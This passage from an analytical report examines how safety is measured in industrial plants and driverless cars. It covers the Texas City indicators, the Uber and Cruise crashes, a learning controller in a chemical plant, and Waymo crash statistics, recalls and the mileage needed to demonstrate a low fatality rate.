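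After the explosion, the CSB called for better indicators of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published a standard set of them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. The United Steelworkers union had withdrawn from the drafting committee, complaining that industry had too much influence over it.

The standard has four tiers. The last column gives examples of what each tier might have recorded at Texas City before the explosion.

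| Tier | What it counts | Possible examples at Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases that cause serious harm or exceed a large threshold quantity | The largest of the eight earlier releases |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Smaller releases from the same stack |
| 3 | Events that test the safeguards without reaching the upper tiers | Startups in which the liquid rose too high |
| 4 | Weaknesses in maintenance, training and other safety work | Faulty level instruments that nobody had repaired |

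Companies are meant to publish their figures for Tiers 1 and 2 and use the other two within each plant. The lower tiers are supposed to give warning before a serious release.

The idea behind Tier 3 is sound because its events can be steps toward a disaster. An overfilled tower needs only a few more failures to cause an explosion, whereas a twisted ankle is usually unrelated to one. But good evidence that the indicators predict major accidents is hard to find. In a 2016 review of research on process-safety indicators, Paul Swuste and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet".

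Serious (Tier 1) releases are too rare to show much about a single plant's risk. Suppose a refinery averages two a year. By chance alone, it would have none in about one year out of seven. If its risk then doubled, it would still have two or fewer in about one year out of four, so its managers might think nothing had changed.

Tier 4 provides more data, but people can improve the figures without improving safety. The CSB described a "check the box" mentality at Texas City, where staff signed off on requirements they had not met. A measure such as the share of training completed would have overstated the quality of the training.

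The problems at BP's refineries also continued after the new indicators were introduced. In 2022, a release of naphtha and a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five that the Baker panel had examined. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects this accident with Texas City. The accident shows that having the indicators is not enough to prevent a fatal release, though one accident can't show that they are useless.

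### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

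| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as "other", an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in its path and recognised an emergency |
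| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel |

The software detected the woman more than 100 metres away, and the car could easily have stopped in that distance. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also treated any object it classified as "other" as stationary.

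The NTSB says the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross outside a marked crossing. More precisely, the software assigned pedestrians near a crossing the goal of using it, but assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still predict that someone would cross mid-block if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and tracking their movement, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

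Uber's software made wrong assumptions about where people walk, and a larger penalty for hitting pedestrians would not have corrected them. Uber presumably already considered killing a jaywalker unacceptable. Ordinary testing had not revealed the danger, even though Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### The delay before braking

Once the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave no warning when the delay began.

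Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over about a year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking may not have caused any of these, but a car that stops without warning is more likely to be hit. The delay therefore gave up some safety in real emergencies to make the ride safer and more comfortable during false alarms.

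Uber also limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could not change faster than 5 m/s³. If braking within these limits could not prevent a crash after the delay, the car was designed to slow down only gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows the effect of these choices. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when it detected the emergency. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39, with about 80% less kinetic energy. If Uber had removed only the delay and kept the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

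The emergency rule did not account for the severity of an unavoidable collision. It treated a crash at 39 mph as no worse than one at 18 mph, although the difference in speed can determine whether a pedestrian survives. A rulebook like nuTonomy's, which can measure the energy transferred to a person's body, would have favoured braking even when it was too late to stop.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the death, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving and did not fully replace it. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system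 might have done worse.

That left the operator as the main protection. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for failing to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures how much an operator watches the road.

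After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is correct, better perception would have prevented the collision even with the old emergency rule.

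### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

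The woman was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again, with the woman trapped underneath, and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped for good only after its software detected that a wheel was slipping. The software had not recognised that a person was there, and if it had not detected the slipping wheel, the car might have travelled up to 100 feet.

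The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gives its purpose as minimising "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others.

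Pulling over after a crash is often safer than stopping in place, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash. But if someone is under the car, pulling over can drag them. Cruise's software pulled over because it had wrongly concluded that the woman had hit the side of the car. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that errors about her location and the car's own position also contributed.

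Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote operator's permission before pulling over. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly, although he has no direct evidence of this.

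Waiting would probably have done little harm. Suppose one collision in 1,000 leaves someone under the car, and that waiting 30 seconds after each collision delays 20 other vehicles. Over 1,000 collisions, the delayed drivers would lose about 167 hours, worth roughly $3,300 at $20 an hour. Almost anyone would pay that to save one person from being dragged. Waiting might not be worthwhile on a motorway, where a stationary car is more likely to cause a second crash.

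Cruise emphasised that the Nissan's driver had caused the accident and, according to KQED, called it an "extremely rare event". Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver started it but argues that a robotaxi must still respond sensibly to other people's mistakes. Exponent found that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane. Earlier, while she was walking across that lane, the car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to take care and slow down, or take other necessary action, when they approach someone in a crossing.

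NHTSA records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that, without a correction, a similar response that risked serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so the company could not have learned that rate by counting such accidents.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also disagreed about what the company had shared with the authorities after the accident. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said that the company had not disclosed the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise told VentureBeat that it had shown the authorities the full video.

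The report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) gave to California's utilities regulator, partly supports both accounts. The firm concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but that internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings. The firm found no proof that the representatives had intended to mislead anyone.

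That finding deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. The firm also couldn't establish which video the motor vehicle department had seen. Smith (2024) notes that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Regulators rely on companies' reports to judge how safe these cars are, so leaving out the most serious part of a crash makes the official statistics less reliable.

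### Comparing the three accidents

Each accident had several causes, which need different remedies. If the performance measure omitted an attribute, the company can add it. If an attribute had the wrong weight, the company can change the trade-off. Perception errors require better sensors or software, and poor management requires changes in how people work. The classification of causes below is partly a matter of judgement.

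| Kind of failure | Texas City | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted attribute | Process safety, in the injury rate | Severity of an unavoidable crash | No clear case |
| Wrong weight | Cost savings over safer equipment | Avoiding false alarms over quick braking | Clearing the road over waiting for help |
| Perception error | Gauge showed the level falling | Software never recognised a pedestrian | Software mistook the type of collision |
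| Poor management | No investigation of earlier releases | Weak supervision of operators | Cars could move after a collision without human approval |

The omission mattered most at Texas City. Even a perfectly accurate injury rate could have shown nothing about the tower. But a better measure alone might not have saved anyone, because BP's managers had done too little about the serious safety problems identified in surveys and audits they had received.

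In the Tempe crash, the perception error caused the emergency and the braking rule made it worse. Correcting either could have helped, but only recognizing the pedestrian earlier would have given the car plenty of time to stop.

The San Francisco crash is the hardest to classify. Cruise's rule allowed a car to stay still after some collisions, so the car might have done so if its software had located the woman. This suggests a perception error. However, the software had just lost track of her a few feet away, and pulling over was safe only if she was not under the car. Even a small chance that she was there should have outweighed the benefit of clearing the lane a few seconds sooner.

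Uber's software made a similar mistake when it treated an unidentified object as stationary. Both cars acted on their best guess as if it were certain, whereas a rational agent in Russell and Norvig's sense would have considered how bad the result would be if the guess was wrong. Making a car more cautious when it is unsure whether a person is in its way can therefore reduce the harm from perception errors that engineers cannot yet prevent.

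## Operating records of plants and driverless taxis

Unlike accident investigations, operating records also cover days when nothing went wrong, so they can show how often a harm happens and whether a new system has changed the rate. They work well for measuring steam use or minor collisions, but not rare harms such as explosions and deaths. Companies write most of these records themselves and choose what to include.

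### A learning controller in a chemical plant

In January 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa used a reinforcement-learning controller to run part of a JSR chemical plant in Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2022) described the test as a world first. It lasted 35 days, which Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022) gives as 840 hours.

The controller ran a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level because swings lower product quality. Waste heat and steam keep the column hot, and steam costs money. According to Yokogawa, operators had been setting two valves by hand because weather changes disturbed the column more than the plant's ordinary control software could handle. The company wanted good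 product, a steady level, little wasted heat and less work for the operators.

Engineers trained the controller on a simulated copy of the plant before connecting it to the real one, so it could have learned the simulator's errors. The 35 days on the real plant were a useful check for this. The controller took over the two valves, and neither company claimed that it replaced the plant's shutdown system, which presumably kept working separately.

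Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's rubber business, had officially adopted the controller after it had run the column for almost a year. According to the companies, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. The longer run is much better evidence than the first, because weather was the main thing the controller had to handle and the first run took place entirely in winter. The controller was in regular use by the time of Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine*.

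Companies have since used similar systems in larger plants. In 2024 the oil company ENEOS and the software firm Preferred Networks said that their AI system was continuously running a crude distillation unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, and that the system was more stable and efficient than manual operation. In 2025 Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco reported that several learning controllers were controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant, and that the process used 10 to 15% less steam and solvent and about 5% less electricity.

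In every case the news came from the plant's owner or its supplier. Trade publications often reprint such announcements, so five articles about a trial may all come from one source. Valve World's *Yokogawa & JSR use AI to control a chemical plant* is one such reprint.

### What a plant trial can detect

Energy savings show up quickly. Suppose a column uses an average of 100 tonnes of steam a day, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. If a controller cuts the average by 10 tonnes, comparing 35 days with it to 35 days without it will almost certainly show the difference. A saving of 5 tonnes would show up a little more than half the time.

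The 35-day test in 2022 was too short to show that serious accidents would be rare. Yokogawa concluded from it that this kind of AI can be safely applied in a real plant, and Hydrocarbon Processing's *Yokogawa, JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* (2022) notes that the project had a government subsidy for industrial safety. But a plant that averaged one accident every 12 days would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of going 35 days without one. By the same standard, a year without an accident only rules out rates above about three a year. To show that a controller causes less than one serious release per 1,000 years, its owners would need about 3,000 years of operation without one, or 30 years at 100 plants.

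Publishing how often a plant's shutdown system and high-level alarms had to act would be more informative. If a column normally triggers its shutdown system about 12 times a year and a new controller raises that to about 24, the increase would be hard to attribute to chance. These counts would also show whether a saving in steam came from running closer to the limits. A plant could make the comparison fairer by switching the controller on and off in randomly chosen weeks, so that the effect of a mild winter isn't mistaken for good control.

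### Miles per disengagement

For years the best-known statistic about self-driving cars was miles per disengagement. California required companies that tested cars with a person behind the wheel to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software failed and handed over control or the person took over for safety. Journalists divided each company's miles by its number of disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

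The ranking was a poor measure of safety. Companies had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and they could choose easy roads. A takeover to avoid a pedestrian counted the same as one to avoid a pothole. A company could also improve its score by having test drivers wait longer before taking over, even if this led to crashes. Suppose two companies use identical software for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, and they do so 100 times and never crash. The other tells them to wait, and they take over 20 times and crash twice. The second company scores 5,000 miles per disengagement and the first scores 1,000.

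In the year to November 2022, Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, about 17,000. Cruise's figure was based on nine disengagements. Less than a year later, Cruise stopped driverless operation after the San Francisco crash. The statistic also doesn't apply to cars without a driver, since no one is there to disengage the system.

### The insurance institute's study

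Crashes per mile are a better measure because they count something people want to avoid. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published the most careful independent comparison so far. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They counted only miles Waymo drove with nobody in the driver's seat, and only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

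| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

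Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than human drivers', at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 68% to 89%, so chance alone can't explain the gap. The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result either. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, but its rate would still have been 67% lower if human drivers had divided their miles among the four areas as Waymo did.

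The Austin result is based on too few crashes to compare Waymo reliably with human drivers. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate.

Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but they had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than the human one. With so few cases, the true rate of cyclist crashes could be anywhere from less than half to more than three times the human rate. A regulator could not be sure from this data that no group of road users was worse off.

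### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else. One report described a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report such things, and they fail to report about half of all their crashes, so the researchers had to find comparable incidents.

| Stage | Number left |
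|---|---|
| Reports from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would probably or possibly report to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those with no driver in the Waymo | 64 |

The researchers used judgement to narrow the 736 cases to 159, or 22% of them. They read the company's description of each case and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted cases in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

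This step greatly affects the result. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. If all 372 had counted, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than human drivers' rate. If only the 25 the researchers felt sure about had counted, the rate would have been 0.5, or 88% lower. Teoh and colleagues also included the 39 doubtful ones.

Even so, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 crashes they left out for Waymo to reach the 203 that would match the human rate. The reports also contain some evidence that the researchers judged sensibly. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

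### Roads, empty cars and average drivers

Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in those years, and Teoh and colleagues removed motorways from the human figures too. But the remaining roads still differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes the miles driven at each speed limit. Slow streets have fewer severe crashes, which makes Waymo look better, but busy city centres have more crashes per mile, which makes it look worse. In San Francisco, for example, the human figures cover Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) gives inconsistent police reporting as another possible reason for the smaller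 gap in San Francisco.

In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so fewer people could get hurt. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If crashes with empty cars had been as likely as the others to have one of these outcomes, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then be about 66% lower than the human rate instead of 75%.

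Whether to correct for empty miles depends on the question being asked. An empty car that hits a wall injures nobody, but it also carries no passengers, and replacing private cars with taxis may increase a city's traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 2.56 crashes per million miles with a passenger, still below the human rate but by much less.

Streetsblog objects in its headline that human drivers are too easy to beat. The study compares Waymo with the average driver, not the "careful and competent" one in Britain's draft standard. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than people have does not by itself make a car "safe", and say it is also legitimate to compare the car with how well people could drive. If careful drivers had half as many crashes as the average, Waymo's overall rate would be 37% lower than theirs, but its rate in San Francisco would be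 30% higher. The study therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than the people now driving on those roads, but does not establish whether they crash less than careful drivers would.

The results also do not apply to other companies, because no other company publishes enough mileage. A rough estimate for Cruise suggests that companies can differ widely. The study found 41 comparable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, and its fleet had covered a little over five million miles, or about eight crashes per million miles. That is about five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes happened, even though Cruise had recorded more than five times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo.

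IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds that the current data collection system could not keep track of a large expansion.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo regularly updates its own published comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, more than five times as many as in the insurance study. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (three, compared with 58 expected from its benchmark). It also reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists (nine instead of 65), which is some reassurance on the point that the insurance study could not settle.

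Waymo's crash count is fairly reliable, since companies must report injuries to NHTSA and outsiders can check Waymo's list against the federal one. The benchmark for human drivers is easier to dispute. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. This gives a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider area. The allowance accounts for only a small part of that difference.

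Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, because a driver in central San Francisco faces more hazards than one in a suburb, but they make its results depend on a statistical model. If the model made human drivers look twice as dangerous as they are, the true reduction in injury crashes would be 64% instead of 82%, which is still large. More precise claims deserve less confidence, such as Waymo's statement in a September 2026 post that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Nobody can count people who were not hurt, so Waymo subtracted its own crashes from the benchmark and assumed one injured person per crash.

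### Stopped school buses

Crash rates omit traffic violations that don't cause a collision. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, driverless Waymos repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says the agency began its investigation after a media report about one incident. That incident involved no crash, so crash reports could not have revealed it.

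Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid delaying certain priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to make room.

Both goals were sensible, but the software gave the wrong one priority. The rule about not holding up buses had caused no known trouble of this kind until another part of the software changed. A designer who checks the priorities only when writing them can therefore miss a conflict that appears later.

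The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts. The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passings, according to The Robot Report. A student was still in the road during one of them, and five happened after Waymo told the district that it had updated the software.

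Driverless taxis continued to pass stopped school buses in 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, so the average driver is a poor standard here too.

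On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, saying that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

Both statements can be true, because the rate of passings may have fallen even if most of them came after the update. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the period since then is almost a year, with a growing fleet and many more people watching. Regulators need the number of passings per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus, before and after the update. But the update clearly did not end the problem, and at least one of the later incidents was caused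 instead by a human mistake that new driving software alone would not correct.

Waiting for collisions would be a poor way to judge this behaviour. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 school buses a year, and one passing in 10,000 hits a child. The fleet would hit a child about once a century, so its crash rate would look the same with or without the fault. The law still forbids passing, because stopping delays a driver only briefly and drivers can't tell which passing will be fatal.

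A crash rate also can't settle whether a car that crashed should have been going more slowly. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records the investigation that followed. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is a good argument about reaction time, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with outside a school at drop-off time.

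### Construction zones and flooded roads

Two more recalls in 2026 concerned how cars respond to hazards they only partly recognise. In April, six Waymos drove past signs for closed ramps and into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

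When a car swerves round one danger into another, it has followed a rule that is usually right. Waymo raised the priority of construction zones, improved the software's ability to recognise them, and made the car slow down when the software detects that it might be in one. The last change is probably the most useful, because it works even when the software can't confirm that the car is in a construction zone.

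The flooded-road recall shows the same uncertainty more plainly. On 20 April an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the software could slow the car in this situation but not stop it. Slowing is a compromise between driving on as normal and stopping, which risks a collision from behind, but it is a bad one if the water is deep. Waymo kept its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely while it worked on a permanent solution.

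Neither recall report mentions an injury. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it would also have left out a crash in a motorway construction zone.

The seven cars on 18 May illustrate another difference from human driving. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may still get it right, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so their accidents can come in clusters. An average accident rate per mile does not show this risk before a cluster occurs.

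### Blocked streets

Crash rates do not measure how often driverless cars get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars normally treat such a light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote assistant a request for confirmation, and that the power cut produced more requests than its staff could answer quickly. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an article on a news aggregator, reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. Both figures need confirmation from an official source.

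Asking for help when unsure was a cautious choice for each car, and Cruise's cars had caused harm by doing it too little. But when hundreds of cars asked at once, they blocked the streets. A performance measure that scores each trip separately can't detect this harm, because it comes from many cars doing the same thing at once and falls on people outside them, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. A city could measure it directly by counting the minutes that driverless cars obstruct traffic and separately recording any delay to emergency vehicles.

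### Safety inside the car

Crash rates also leave out most of what riders experience. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars that entered a construction zone near San Francisco, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt, so the ride does not appear in injury statistics.

Other people can also endanger riders. In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed stopped while they blocked its way, as it should for pedestrians, but a human driver might have reversed or shouted at them.

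On the other hand, human drivers are also a risk. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Uber had received a report of sexual assault or misconduct in the United States about every eight minutes, on average, from 2017 to 2022. Some of these were complaints about passengers, and most concerned less serious misconduct. Driverless taxis may well be safer for riders in this respect, because there is no driver in the car. To find out, someone would have to count threats and assaults per million trips in both kinds of taxi, using the same definitions.

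### How many miles without a death

The crash that people fear most is also the hardest to measure. Suppose a fleet wants to show that it causes less than one death per 100 million miles, a little better than the recent American average for all roads. If deaths happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in M miles is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda M}$$

To have 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the fleet must drive so far that a rate of λ would have produced no deaths only 5% of the time:

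$$e^{-\lambda M}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad M=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

If λ is one per 100 million miles, M is about 300 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation using the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles.

By this standard, the 50 million miles in the insurance study are too few to compare Waymo's rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in that period. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none about one time in three.

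Waymo says it covers more than 4 million miles a week, so its total must have passed 300 million miles in about August 2026. No other fleet is known to have driven that far. Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, reported about 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles) by October 2025.

But Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo that had stopped in traffic, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe after running into the back of a Waymo and then being hit by another car. Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety.

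| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 474 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 630 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 775 million | 352 million |

No fleet has yet met the target of one death per 100 million miles. Waymo has had two deaths, and if it drives 4 million miles a week with no more, it would reach 630 million miles in early 2028.

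The comparison includes crashes in which the Waymo did nothing wrong because the human figures include such crashes too. It is fairer to use a human rate that counts cars in fatal crashes rather than deaths. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics count one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. The rate of 2.2 per 100 million in the last column counts cars, using the insurance study's figures for human drivers. If Waymo has been in only two fatal crashes, it has probably only just driven far enough to show that its rate is lower than the human one. With a third fatal crash, it would take several more months of driving to settle the question.

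Serious injuries give an earlier indication than deaths. Waymo has recorded three serious-injury crashes where its benchmark predicts 58, which is strong evidence of a reduction even if the benchmark is far too high. At Texas City, a low injury rate did not mean a low risk of explosions. On the road, however, serious and fatal crashes often differ only in speed or luck, so a large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. This is less certain on motorways, where crashes are faster and Waymo's driverless cars have travelled little.

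All these totals also combine many versions of the software. At Waymo's present rate, a release used for eight weeks covers about 32 million miles, roughly a tenth of what the zero-death test requires. The release that made cars drive past school buses was in wide use for about eight weeks.
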